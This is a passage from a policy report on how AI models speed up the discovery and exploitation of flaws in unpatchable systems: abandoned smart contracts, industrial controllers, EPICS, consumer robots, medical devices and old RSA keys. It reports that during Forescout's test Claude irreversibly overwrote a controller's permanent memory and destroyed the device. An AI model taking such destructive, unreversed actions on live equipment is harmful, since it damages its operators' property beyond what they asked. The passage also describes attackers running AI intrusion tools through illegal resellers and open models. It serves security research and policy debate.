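Crowdfund Insider's *AI Is Accelerating Discovery of DeFi and Smart Contract Attack Vectors* reports that Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency transactions, identified five services that lost money through contracts whose source code was unpublished. Truebit lost by far the most. Trusted Volumes lost $5.9 million, Aperture $3.2 million and Ekubo $1.4 million. Some developers withhold source code so that attackers have less to study, but anyone can still read the compiled program on the blockchain. Chainalysis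 argues that language models can now search such programs far faster than people can. This fits Finite State's experience with the refrigeration controller, where its agents found flaws without the source code.

It is unclear whether an AI model helped the attacker rob Truebit. Chainalysis saw signs that the attacker had scanned contracts systematically, but an ordinary program could also have done that. Anthropic's test gives some reason to doubt that AI was involved. Only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 could exploit the Truebit contract in simulation, and both came out after the theft. The Anthropic models available in January failed in all eight attempts. The attacker might have guided one of those models past the difficult steps or used another company's model, but the theft is not good evidence of an AI working alone.

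### The contracts that Aztec Labs gave up

Aztec Connect is a clearer example of an unpatchable system. It was a privacy service for Ethereum users that its developer, Aztec Labs, shut down in 2023. Aztec Labs had repaired an earlier flaw while it still held the administrators' keys. In April 2024 it renounced control of the contracts, according to Rekt's *Aztec Connect*. Without the keys, no one could change the code.

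On 14 June 2026 an attacker took about $2.1 million from one of the abandoned contracts. The Defiant's *Aztec Connect Drained of $2.1M Through Deprecated Contract Three Years After Shutdown* reports that Aztec Labs confirmed the theft and could no longer control the contract. Within days, a second theft hit what Aztec Labs called "a deprecated Aztec payments product from 2021", which was also immutable and beyond the company's control. Rekt's *Aztec Bridge* puts that loss at about $2.165 million.

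BlockSec noted that both thefts used the same general kind of flaw, although the contracts were separate. The second attacker may have learned from the first theft where to look, or may already have known about both flaws. If the first theft prompted the second, it shows how a disclosure can endanger related products. A browser maker that learned of a theft from its users would check similar code and repair it. Aztec Labs could check its old contracts but not repair them, so it could at most warn depositors.

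Aztec Connect also shows the limits of a general warning. The service had been closed for three years, yet its contracts still held millions of dollars. Some depositors may have lost their keys or forgotten about the money, and others may have thought it was safe to leave it there. A specific warning might have persuaded the last group to withdraw, but it would not have helped people who could not be reached or could not withdraw. Only a rescue could have saved their money, and the rescuers would have acted without Safe Harbor's legal protection.

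Before an operator gives up its keys, it can search the contract for flaws with the best available models, repair what they find and help depositors leave. Aztec Labs did not have Mythos-class models in 2024, but an operator closing a service now could use one, and could reasonably be expected to do so before making the code permanent. A later model may still find flaws that the search missed.

Aztec Labs' statements do not establish that either attacker used AI. The contracts' source code was public, and skilled people had been finding flaws in such code without AI for years.

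### Stolen keys and flawed code

Total losses from cryptocurrency hacks have fallen, although they might be expected to rise if AI had already made contract flaws much easier to exploit. The Block's *Crypto hack losses fall below $1 billion in H1 2026* (2026) reports figures from Immunefi, a company that runs reward programmes for people who report flaws. Cryptocurrency projects lost about $972 million in the first half of 2026, less than half of what they lost in the same period of 2025. But Immunefi counted 207 incidents, the most it had recorded for a half-year.

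Cheap vulnerability discovery might produce this pattern of more frequent, smaller thefts, but the figures don't prove that it is the cause. They combine thefts that exploit flawed code with other kinds, and Immunefi finds that the worst damage increasingly comes from stolen keys, faulty infrastructure and badly protected administrator access.

CertiK counted $268.2 million in losses in November 2026. Rivas (2026), in *11 Crypto Wallet Breaches Cost $208 Million in November*, reports that 11 wallet breaches accounted for $207.6 million, or 77%, of that total. An AI developer that restricted searches of smart contracts would have done little to prevent the losses from wallet breaches, and publishing the contracts' flaws would not have caused them.

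A thief can also take over an upgradeable contract by stealing its upgrade key. The November losses don't measure this danger, because most keys stolen in wallet breaches control money directly rather than a contract's code. But the losses suggest that an operator with poor security could make a contract less safe by keeping the power to repair it.

The recent record is fairly good for flaws in code alone. Immunefi calculates that thefts through such flaws took 0.66% of the money held in these systems in 2025, excluding unusually large losses caused by poor operational security. It also counts about 1,238 critical flaws that researchers reported responsibly, against about 320 that attackers exploited. However, Immunefi has an interest in showing that reward programmes work, and nobody can count the flaws that finders kept secret.

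Rewards help explain why so many people report flaws instead of exploiting them. In the first half of 2026, Immunefi's customers paid $13.45 million for 837 valid reports, or about $16,000 each. GPT-5's scan of live contracts cost $1,738 for each flaw it found. The two figures cover different kinds of contract, and flaws are harder to find in a valuable service with many reviewers than in a small new one. Still, a person can make a living by reporting flaws where operators pay for reports. An abandoned contract usually has no operator to pay, so a person who finds a flaw in one may have no way to profit except by stealing what the contract holds.

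## Evidence from industrial controllers, medical devices and old infrastructure

The main public tests of AI on physical equipment are smaller and harder to compare than those on smart contracts. This is because researchers testing smart contracts can count the stolen money and reset the simulated blockchain after every attempt, while those testing a factory controller have to obtain one and may break it. Companies that sell security products ran most of the tests on physical equipment.

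### A controller that did not survive the test

Forescout, which sells tools for monitoring industrial networks, had already written an exploit for one model of programmable logic controller made by WAGO. In a test reported at the start of September 2026, its researchers had Claude adapt the exploit to a similar WAGO model. The exploit targets a flaw in a component that other manufacturers also use, and the flaw has been in the CVE catalogue since 2021.

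The researchers gave Claude the old exploit, the second controller's compiled software and a real unit for testing. They had no source code and no way to watch the controller's memory while it ran. After one failed session, Claude produced an attack that crashed the controller, but making it run an attacker's code took much longer. Claude pursued false leads and read irrelevant code. The researchers switched to a stronger model, Opus 4.6, pointed it towards the right part of the program and helped it interpret what it found.

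That final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes, spread over several days, and cost $535.74 in model fees. It ended with two harmless demonstrations in which the controller sent a short network message. Claude had written both within 12 minutes of getting past the main obstacle. The researchers then tried to extend the exploit into a program for controlling the device remotely. During that attempt Claude overwrote part of the controller's permanent memory, and the device never worked again.

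Forescout accepts that, for now, the same researcher could have adapted the exploit faster and more cheaply without AI, and without ruining the controller. The fees are only part of the cost. A researcher paid $100 an hour to attend the whole session would have added about $850, not counting the earlier sessions or the ruined controller.

TechRadar's *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT* concludes that the effort and expense make such attacks impractical for criminals, though not for states. Effort is the more convincing reason, because a ransomware gang can easily find $500 but may not have anyone who can correct Claude's mistakes about a controller.

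Criminals often have easier options. Jones (2026), in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*, links the test to water utilities, which use controllers of this general kind. Forescout notes that the attackers who recently disrupted operations at US water facilities did so through controllers exposed to the internet, without any exploit this sophisticated.

AI can probably do more now than the test showed. Mythos Preview was far better than Opus 4.6 at writing exploits for Firefox, so a newer model would presumably need less help with a controller too. The Firefox results are a poor guide to how much less, however, because anyone can read the browser's source code.

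Claude was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. The exploit for the known flaw took days. In an early session, when a researcher asked Claude to locate that flaw, it pointed to a different mistake in the same software. The researchers checked the mistake, thought it might be an unreported flaw, and set it aside for later.

Owners of the controller can switch off services they don't need and limit which machines can reach it. Forescout also advises them not to ignore a flaw just because it looks hard to exploit. This supports Sistany's point that such judgements depend on how much an attacker's time is assumed to be worth.

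The flaw had been public for years, so neither keeping quiet about it nor a rule against searching old controllers for new flaws would have made a difference here. Of the possible access rules discussed earlier, a limit on writing exploits is the most relevant, but a developer can enforce it only on models it controls.

### Four flaws in frozen control software

EPICS (Experimental Physics and Industrial Control System) is open-source software that runs particle accelerators and other large scientific machines. In October 2026, Cipher, an autonomous research system built by Causal Security, was reported to have found four flaws in EPICS. The search took 3 hours and 49 minutes. The flaws were between 14.5 and 31.5 years old.

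In *AI uncovers decades-old vulnerabilities in EPICS software* (The IT Nerd, 2026), Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that Cipher started with no knowledge of EPICS, and that an attacker could reach all four flaws without logging in. Cipher also demonstrated that an attacker could corrupt the program's memory in a controlled way, which is serious but far short of steering a particle beam.

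The EPICS case is about the clearest example so far of the Ptaceks' argument about scarce attention. Krell says that auditing unfamiliar software used to take a researcher months and yield only a handful of flaws. Anyone can read the EPICS source code, but auditing it wasn't worth many people's time.

The fix is available in a new version of EPICS and as a patch for supported older versions. But laboratories leave their installations unchanged for years at a time, because rebuilding a control system means stopping the experiments. Krell says that finding a flaw in four hours only matters "if you can deploy the fix without shutting down the beam."

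EPICS is therefore unpatchable only temporarily, and how long depends on the laboratory's schedule. A laboratory with a long shutdown planned for the winter benefits a good deal from the discovery. The discovery also warns a laboratory that will run unchanged until 2030, but the published fix may guide attackers to the flaws in the meantime. Krell advises laboratories to let only authorised machines on the control network communicate with the software until they can patch it. A national laboratory with its own computing staff can probably manage that, so EPICS is an easier test of disclosure than a small waterworks would be.

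### The robot maker that refused reports

For some products, the manufacturer is the obstacle to patching. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026) tested a Hookii robotic lawnmower, a HOBOT window-cleaning robot and a Hypershell powered exoskeleton that helps its wearer walk. They used CAI, an AI tool developed by Alias Robotics, where most of the researchers work.

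The researchers gave CAI only the name of each product. People guided the assessments and stepped in for safety reasons when a test spread to the makers' online services. In about seven hours of total working time, CAI helped find 38 flaws: 9 in a lawnmower, 12 in an exoskeleton and 17 in a window cleaner. The researchers rated 30 as high or critical in severity.

The researchers write that such work would once have taken months, but elsewhere estimate that experts would have needed about 33 hours. Even that may be too high, since a separate human team examined the exoskeleton and got similar results in about five hours. The researchers acknowledge that their times are approximate and not controlled measurements. AI probably did speed up the work, but these were also easy targets. All three products had basic failures in checking who was sending them commands, and a competent person might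 have found many of the same flaws in an afternoon.

The results varied in how much they proved. The researchers sent the window cleaner unauthorized motor commands, and it carried them out. They say a nearby attacker might be able to switch off its suction while it clings to a window, but they did not report doing so. In the exoskeleton's code they found a mistake that might reverse a motor setting, but they did not confirm it with a working exploit. The lawnmower test had the widest reach, giving access to 267 machines that belonged to other people.

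The researchers tried to contact all three manufacturers. Hypershell replied that it was "not pursuing vulnerability disclosure reports or external security research submissions." The researchers also write that manufacturers decline to fix flaws even when notified, but they quote only Hypershell's refusal. Manufacturers selling in the EU will find it harder to refuse such reports once the Cyber Resilience Act's broader duties begin in December 2027.

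Unlike an immutable contract, these robots can be fixed. The exoskeleton and the window cleaner both accept updates, and some of the worst problems were in the companies' servers, where one repair would protect every customer. Hypershell's customers have to wait for a fix because the company will not accept a vulnerability report, and no rule about access to AI would change that.

Isolating a device can also be difficult. The lawnmower has its own mobile-phone connection, separate from the household's Wi-Fi, so a firewall on the home network can't block traffic sent over it. The researchers found no documented way for the owner to turn the connection off. The owner can either stop using the machine or accept the risk.

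The researchers say they are withholding exploitation details until patches arrive, though they name the products and describe the weaknesses. They also chose not to request CVE entries because, they say, the catalogue does little to get products repaired. But it is one of the few places where a shop or an owner might look up a product whose maker has said nothing.

A further problem is that owning a robot lawnmower does not give someone the right to examine its maker's servers. The exoskeleton test exposed a support mailbox with an estimated 3,300 emails. A rule requiring proof of ownership would allow a search of the robot but not of the online service it depends on, where some of the most serious flaws were.

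### What carries over to medical devices

A hospital infusion pump has a lot in common with the WAGO controller. It runs compact, closed-source software and may stay in service for many years, and a researcher usually needs a real unit to check whether an exploit works. If AI can find flaws in controllers, it can probably find them in pumps too.

However, the share of medical device vulnerabilities found with AI is hard to measure from outside. Public advisories have to identify the product and the flaw, but need not mention whether a model helped to find it. Researchers hired by manufacturers have normally signed confidentiality agreements, and manufacturers have a strong interest in keeping the commercial information in their FDA cybersecurity filings private. A count of vulnerabilities publicly credited to AI would therefore be a minimum, perhaps far below the true number.

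The exoskeleton is the closest of these cases to a medical device because it moves a person's legs, but Hypershell sells it to consumers. The FDA's rules would make it harder for the maker of a new medical exoskeleton to refuse vulnerability reports. They do less for the older devices that hospitals most need help with.

Claude was doing what Forescout's researchers had asked when it destroyed the controller. Forescout considers an authorised agent making a mistake on live equipment a more immediate risk than one that decides to attack. A hospital should not let an AI agent probe a pump that is attached to a patient, or the only scanner in the building. It needs a spare to test, and a small hospital may not have one. Manufacturers are much better placed to do the testing because they have plenty of units and know how each should behave.

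A working exploit would not be enough to show how dangerous a flaw in a medical device is. WannaCry stopped scanners and delayed appointments, which staff noticed at once. A pump that delivered the wrong dose unnoticed would be much worse, but an attacker would have to understand the treatment as well as the software, and avoid detection by alarms and nurses. A severity score for the software alone reflects little of the potential harm to patients or the difficulty of causing it.

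The US government has begun to treat the problem as urgent. In late October 2026 the White House launched an initiative to protect rural hospitals and critical medical devices, according to a headline on The IT Nerd.

### Old keys in old hardware

Some ageing equipment depends on cryptography that was strong when the maker installed it. *RSA*, a widely used method for encrypting and signing data, has a public key that contains a very large number. Anyone who finds that number's two prime factors can work out the private key. In a 1024-bit key, the number has about 309 digits. NIST, the US standards agency, has long ruled out making new signatures with keys that short, though it still allows checking old ones.

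An old device may check the signature on every update against a 1024-bit key stored in read-only memory, where the maker cannot replace it. If an attacker could forge the maker's signature, the device would accept a malicious update. It is unclear how many such devices are still running.

In November 2026 Google DeepMind published two papers on these keys. The fullest account is Antipov (2026), *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, in Russian. Two AI agents, working with cryptographers, repeated a signature forgery that another group had carried out in September. The earlier experiment took five months and 1,380 core-years (years of work by a single processor core). The agents took under four days and 391 core-years. They wrote about 33,500 lines of code, ran 336 experiments and fixed their own errors.

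Most of the reduction in computation came from better programming, not from a new way to break RSA. The computation still took 391 core-years, which would cost nearly $70,000 at an assumed price of two cents per core-hour.

The conditions were also artificial, since the agents attacked a software stand-in for a signing device and worked on a test problem prepared in advance. A real attacker would have to get the signing system to answer about four billion requests on data the attacker chose, which would take 15 months on a device that signs 100 messages a second. The forgery also does not reveal the private key.

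The attacker has to send all those requests to whoever signs the updates, not to the devices that check them. A maker can therefore block this forgery for every old device at once, without touching any of them, by restricting what its signing system will accept. According to Antipov, the attack as described does not work if the signing device itself computes the short digest of the message it signs. But if the maker is gone and someone else has its signing equipment, nobody may be able to impose the restriction.

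Factoring the key is a different matter, because it needs nothing from the maker. DeepMind's other paper proposes sharing much of the work among many keys. Let *C* be the cost of factoring one 1024-bit key by itself. The shared preparation costs about *C*, and each key after that costs about *C*/30. The total for *n* keys is then

*C* + *nC*/30

instead of *nC*. For 100 keys that is about 4.3*C* instead of 100*C*.

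Antipov puts *C* at between 500,000 and a million core-years. At two cents per core-hour, that is roughly $90 million to $175 million for one key. If the method works as proposed, 100 keys would cost about $4 million to $8 million each. A government might pay that for the keys that protect another country's old infrastructure, but an ordinary criminal would not. Nobody has implemented the method, and the estimated saving comes from a mathematical model.

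The safety margin for old keys was already shrinking. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) describes how Stephen Weis used Claude in September to adapt existing software and factor an 896-bit number. This took ten days and the equivalent of about 30 years of computing on a single graphics processor. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure.

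Antipov links to both DeepMind papers and does not mention anything being withheld. Open publication seems reasonable here because the factoring method is untested, the forgery needs unusual access, and experts had been telling people to abandon these keys for years. Owners whose hardware cannot change its key get little from the papers except another reason to replace the hardware.

### Warnings without details

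AI companies handled their early discoveries fairly openly, but became more secretive about later ones. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks on two encryption and signature methods, though the attacks did not affect any system in use. On 30 November, after showing drafts to outside cryptographers and the US government, the company published theoretical papers on newer methods meant to resist quantum computers. It said the results had no practical consequences for today's security.

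Two days later, the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the White House's cyber office issued a much vaguer warning that AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries" affecting some cryptography now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies said these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption. According to *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto), the NSA did not say which systems were affected or what the discoveries were. Eight companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, supported the faster move.

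In *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays press reports that unpublished findings at OpenAI and Anthropic, separate from Anthropic's November papers, prompted the warning. Some people have since called the coverage overblown, but Google and Mozilla took it seriously enough to announce on 3 December that they would move away from P-256, a common cryptographic standard.

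After asking for silence, the Trump administration asked the labs to stop this line of research, according to an Axios report of 6 December cited in Mowshowitz's *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (2026). Mowshowitz also cites a Reuters report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had stopped. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the results.

This is the closest thing yet to a special rule for systems that cannot be repaired quickly. The government restricted one type of discovery for all users, and the public got a warning with the technical details removed. That may be enough for Google and Mozilla, because they can update their browsers remotely.

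The owner of a thirty-year-old controller is in a worse position. If the controller's cryptography is built into a chip, the owner cannot change it or tell from the warning whether that chip is affected. An owner who can afford to replace only five of fifty controllers needs to know which five to replace. Officials could tell manufacturers privately and let them advise their customers, but that would not help the customers of a manufacturer that has closed.

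### From a flaw to physical harm

The tests produced very different kinds of results. None injured anyone or damaged anything beyond the equipment on the bench. The last column of the table is an assessment of the owner's most useful response.

| Target | Source code available to the tester? | Real device used? | Most serious effect shown | What owners can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAGO controller | No | Yes | Ran the testers' instructions, then failed permanently | Limit who can reach it |
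| EPICS | Yes | Not needed to study the code | Controlled memory corruption | Restrict access, then update at the next shutdown |
| Consumer robots | No | Yes | Obeyed unauthorised commands; exposed other customers' machines and data | Stop using them, or wait for the maker |
| RSA-1024 signatures | Not relevant | No, a software stand-in | One forged signature on a test problem | Ask the maker to restrict signing, or replace the device |

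The need for a physical device seems to hinder the exploitation of flaws in old equipment more than their discovery. Claude found its possible new flaw using only the WAGO controller's compiled software, much as Finite State's agents had done with the refrigeration controller. Exploiting a flaw reliably took a real controller and someone prepared to lose it. An attacker who practises on a test device also has to match the victim's exact model and software version.

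An attacker who controls a device still has to know what it does in that particular plant, and then defeat any other safeguards on the process. In earlier research, Forescout worked through a scenario in which an attacker overrides the safety system of a movable bridge. This took a great deal of expertise and effort, and Forescout advised at the time that most owners should probably not make such attacks a high priority.

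Forescout counted the dead controller as a setback because it wanted a working implant, but for an extortionist that damage may be enough. A failed exploit against a browser usually just makes the user restart the program, whereas one that disables a factory's controller might stop production until somebody finds a replacement, which could take weeks for a discontinued model.

The age of code is a poor guide to danger. The EPICS flaws went unnoticed for decades, which mostly shows how few people looked for them. The flaws in the robots, which are recent products, were at least as easy to find. Age matters more for repair, because an old product is more likely to be part of an installation that can't be changed or to have no manufacturer left to fix it.

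### Who reports the tests

Almost everyone who publishes these results benefits from alarm about them. Forescout sells monitoring, Alias Robotics sells protection for robots, and AI companies gain from showing what their models can do. Roland Lindsey of Finite State, another vendor, told The IT Nerd that most systems contain undiscovered flaws that would let an attacker take control remotely. "If you haven't seen them in your systems, you haven't looked," he said. That may be true, but a customer who finds nothing can't disprove it, because a vendor can always say the search wasn't thorough enough.

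The findings can be true even though commercial interests are involved. Forescout's account is the most credible because it includes so many details that would hurt a sales pitch, such as the wrong turns, the expert help and the ruined controller. The robot study's claims about severity and speed call for more caution, because the researchers rated the flaws themselves and estimated how long human experts would have taken.

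Security companies also report many flaws without crediting AI. Forescout's BRIDGE:BREAK project reported 22 new flaws in serial-to-IP converters, small boxes that connect old equipment to modern networks, and the press release does not attribute them to an AI model. Forescout also found tens of thousands of these converters exposed online. Products like these had many undiscovered flaws before anyone used AI to search them, so a long list of flaws from an AI tool is weak evidence of what the AI added.

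The bigger gap is that the controller, EPICS and robot results don't include the number of systems searched. Xiao and colleagues reported how many live contracts they had searched as well as how many flaws they found, so a reader can work out how often a search succeeds. If Cipher found four flaws in the first unfamiliar program it tried, old infrastructure is in serious trouble, but the same four flaws would mean much less if it had tried fifty others and found nothing. An independent laboratory could settle this fairly cheaply by buying a random sample of old controllers and medical devices and searching each for the same length of time. It could then publish the number of failed searches and give the details of any flaws only to the people who can act on them.

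## Would attackers find the same flaws anyway?

A laboratory that told only owners about a flaw in an old controller would be relying on attackers not to find it. Secrecy protects everyone who runs the controller if attackers are unlikely to find the flaw, but if they will find it within months, secrecy mostly keeps owners who weren't told from preparing. People who want to restrict discovery and people who want tools and findings to circulate are therefore divided over *rediscovery*, which is when someone else independently finds the same flaw.

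Withholding a finding relies on others rarely rediscovering the flaw. A developer can try to keep rediscovery rare by withholding a model that would help attackers find it, but this works only until attackers get an equally good tool.

### An old argument about plentiful flaws

In 2004 Eric Rescorla asked whether looking for security holes was a good idea. In Sistany's summary, he argued that removing one flaw hardly matters if a program has many others, and that finding a flaw achieves less than it seems to if someone else would have found it anyway. According to *SoK*, a 2026 review of AI's abilities in vulnerability research by Lbath, Suri and colleagues, Rescorla looked for signs that searching was depleting the flaws in mature software but found no clear evidence. In 2006 Ozment and Schechter did observe a decline in flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had audited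 it for years.

In 2017 Ablon and Bogart of RAND, a research organisation, studied zero-days that somebody was keeping private and estimated that other people independently found about 5.7% of them each year. The figure covers honest finders as well as attackers, and it probably leaves out people who found a flaw and kept quiet about it.

Even this low rate adds up over the life of industrial equipment. If *r* is the chance each year that someone else finds a flaw, the chance that someone has found it within *n* years is

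1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*

The table applies this to RAND's rate and to two higher, invented ones.

| Yearly chance of rediscovery | Within 1 year | Within 10 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND) | 6% | 44% | 83% |
| 20% | 20% | 89% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |

The formula assumes a constant rate, but a flaw that survives its first few years is probably harder to find than most, so the long-run figures in the top row are likely too high. Still, secrecy was already a doubtful way to protect a thirty-year-old controller before AI models could search for flaws.

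A low rate of rediscovery can also make secrecy look more useful than it is. Suppose a controller has 50 flaws, all equally hard to find, and a researcher and an attacker each find one. The chance that they have found the same one is only 2%, but the attacker can get in whether or not the researcher stays silent. If the controller had a single flaw, silence might have protected it for years. Rare rediscovery therefore favours secrecy where flaws are scarce or hardly anyone is looking, and cheap AI search makes it harder to assume that hardly anyone is looking.

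Rescorla's doubt that finding flaws improves security when flaws are plentiful applies fully to systems that cannot be patched. OpenBSD's developers fix the flaws they find, so searching it may eventually leave fewer, but searching a controller that cannot be patched never reduces the number of flaws in it.

### Signs that finders now collide more often

AI could raise the rate of rediscovery because it lets more people search for flaws, and many of them use the same few models. Human experts have different habits and favourite targets, but two strangers who run the same model on the same program may well get overlapping results.

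The number of searchers has grown. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 new entries in the CVE catalogue from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The 2026 entries credited 10,326 different finders, compared with 3,987 a year earlier, and 70% of the credits went to people or organisations that had never received one before. AI's share of the increase is uncertain, because fewer than 3% of the entries name an AI system as the finder and most name no tool.

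Separate searches have sometimes found the same flaw. Three parties reported the critical PHP flaw mentioned earlier, all within six weeks. In the smart-contract scan of October 2025, models from two companies found the same two flaws, and a thief exploited one of them four days later. Linux's developers now ask people to treat any bug they find with a language model as already public.

However, different models do not find all the same flaws. In 12 of the 22 smart-contract thefts that Peng and colleagues studied, some agents found the flaw and others missed it. The flaws that nearly every agent found are the least likely to stay secret.

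No public study seems to have made an estimate like RAND's for AI-assisted search. The PHP case attracted attention partly because several people had found the same flaw, so it cannot show how often that happens. A better method would be to take the flaws one team found and kept private, then count how many others found over the following year. Anthropic, which shortened its disclosure deadlines partly because of such overlap, could do this with its own unpublished findings.

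Lbath and colleagues report that CVE entries issued by makers for their own software rose 2.8 times in 2026, while those from outside researchers and reward programmes rose 1.6 times. This suggests that owners of code have gained the most from AI search so far. Abandoned products don't get this benefit, because a manufacturer that has closed cannot find flaws before attackers do.

### How far open models trail the restricted ones

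In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to measure how long attackers must wait for an open-weight model comparable to the best closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares open-weight models with closed models released earlier. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks, ranging from exercises for a technically minded beginner to work for someone with ten years' experience.

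GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on these tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. It did only as well as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2, on a longer test that simulated a 32-step attack on a company network. AISI estimated that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The institute concluded that open models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

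AISI had fewer of the longer tests and treats them as weaker evidence. The simulated networks also had no staff trying to stop the attack. But AISI made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

The open models were also cheaper. One full attempt at a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek did not get as far. For the price of one Opus attempt, an attacker could make about seventy with DeepSeek, which may largely make up for its weaker performance.

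The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also put GLM-5.2's cyber abilities level with those of Opus 4.6 in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). SecureWorld's headline, *China's GLM-5.2 Just Matched Mythos on Bug-Finding*, therefore gives too strong an impression of the model's overall ability. CAISI later found that another open-weight model, Kimi K3, was better than GLM-5.2.

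Other ways of measuring the delay give longer figures.

| Comparison | How far open-weight models trail |
|---|---|
| AISI, separate cyber tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network attacks | Nearly 7 months for GLM-5.2 |
| Lbath and colleagues, twelve security benchmarks | About 8 months |
| Lbath and colleagues, finding flaws in real software unaided, with most reports correct | About 10 months |
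| Lbath and colleagues, the same with an expert's accuracy | About 14 months |

The last two rows are based on the first documented use of each kind of model. Lbath and colleagues regard these figures as upper limits because someone may have used an open model successfully before anyone wrote about it.

### Do attackers need the best models?

Some people doubt that attackers have to wait for models like Mythos. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that researchers can already find many of the same bugs without them. It adds that Aisle, a security company, claimed its own AI agents had outperformed Mythos in several tests.

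A bolder claim is that even small open models can find flaws credited to the best models. The main objection is that a tester who knows the answer can point a small model at the right code. Much of the difficulty in a large program is deciding where to look, so a model that can recognise a mistake in a single page of code might never find it among a million lines. A fair test would give the small model the whole program and count its false alarms.

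Lbath and colleagues avoided this problem by crediting a system with discovery only if nobody had pointed it to a suspected flaw. Open-weight models still met this standard. In April 2026, Chrome's developers confirmed flaws reported by an agent running on Kimi K2.5. In October, 94.5% of the reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro produced on a company's production code were correct. Both models are very large, so these results provide little evidence about small ones. But they do show that an attacker with enough computing power can search unfamiliar code without Anthropic's or OpenAI's permission.

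### Anthropic's forecast

On 22 May 2026, Cheng and colleagues predicted that models as capable as Mythos would become widely available within six to twelve months. By one measure, this took about three months.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company had trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities, and considered it capable enough to warrant two weeks of safety testing before releasing the weights. It then released them under a permissive licence. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary limit with the lasting registration requirements that OpenAI and Anthropic place on their strongest cyber models. Two weeks may be enough for a security company to test its products against a new model, but it doesn't help a plant that needs a year to isolate its controllers.

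Anthropic compared GLM-5.3, an open model, with Mythos Preview on flaws in browser engines. Lbath and colleagues report that GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 12% of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 14%, a difference too small to show that either is better. Mythos Preview had reached its first partners only four months earlier. AISI had warned in July that it could not predict from its figures whether open models would match the leap that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April, but GLM-5.3 soon did so, at least on this test.

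A single benchmark doesn't establish that the two models are equal at everything, and nobody has published a similar comparison on industrial equipment. Still, Anthropic's forecast now looks too cautious, and a policy that relied on a twelve-month delay would have had less than half that time.

Some people point out that wide availability has not brought disaster either, according to Epoch AI, a research group. Their example is GPT-5.5, which rivalled Mythos Preview on several cyber benchmarks and whose launch did not lead to a catastrophe. But GPT-5.5 is a closed model whose use OpenAI can monitor, unlike a copy of GLM-5.3 running on an attacker's own machines.

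The restricted models have meanwhile moved ahead again. On 1 December, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the warning followed AISI's finding that two AI models had solved its hardest hacking test, even though the test contained no deliberately planted flaw.

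Lawfare interprets an alert from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, to mean that governments can no longer confine powerful offensive abilities to well-meaning users. This is true of the abilities that were restricted in the spring, but not yet of those that only the newest closed models have. Judging by the recent record, it may become true of those too in less than a year.

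### Known flaws need no rediscovery

Attackers can use a published flaw without having to find it themselves. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview turned newly disclosed vulnerabilities into working exploits in hours, a job that used to take weeks. By October researchers had shown that GLM-5.3 could develop attacks on six Firefox releases from information that was public when each came out. A system that accepts no updates remains open to every published flaw in it, unless something else blocks the attack.

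The many flaws being discovered in maintained software add to that list. Lbath and colleagues found that reports of severe flaws at least ten years old were 6 to 11 times as frequent between July and October 2026 as in 2025. They could establish the age of most flaws in the Linux kernel but only 2% to 3% of the others, so the figure may not hold for software in general. Each published fix can expose old devices that still contain the flawed code, as with the library shared by a web server and an infusion pump.

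Attackers do not yet seem to be exploiting flaws sooner after disclosure. Among flaws that entered CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities within 90 days of publication, the median time to entry was two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. Google's estimate of the average time to exploit a flaw has fallen steeply since 2018, but it had reached five days by 2023, before AI systems were finding flaws in real software. AI therefore cannot explain most of the fall.

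These records have a large gap for unpatchable systems. CISA lists a flaw only when it has reliable evidence of an attack, and an owner who doesn't monitor an old controller may never notice one. Lbath and colleagues also acknowledge that attackers may be using AI in ways the catalogues do not capture.

### What officials have seen attackers do

*UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that, at the beginning of November, experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the rise in discovered flaws. Richard Horne, head of Britain's NCSC, warned that attackers could now find long-tolerated vulnerabilities "at a scale that was once unimaginable".

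Three weeks later, on 24 November, NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. The attackers were using software built for authorised security tests, which lets an AI model plan and carry out an intrusion. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that they ran it on cheap open models or on access bought from illegal resellers. Such resale means that restrictions on a closed model can fail before an open model matches its capabilities.

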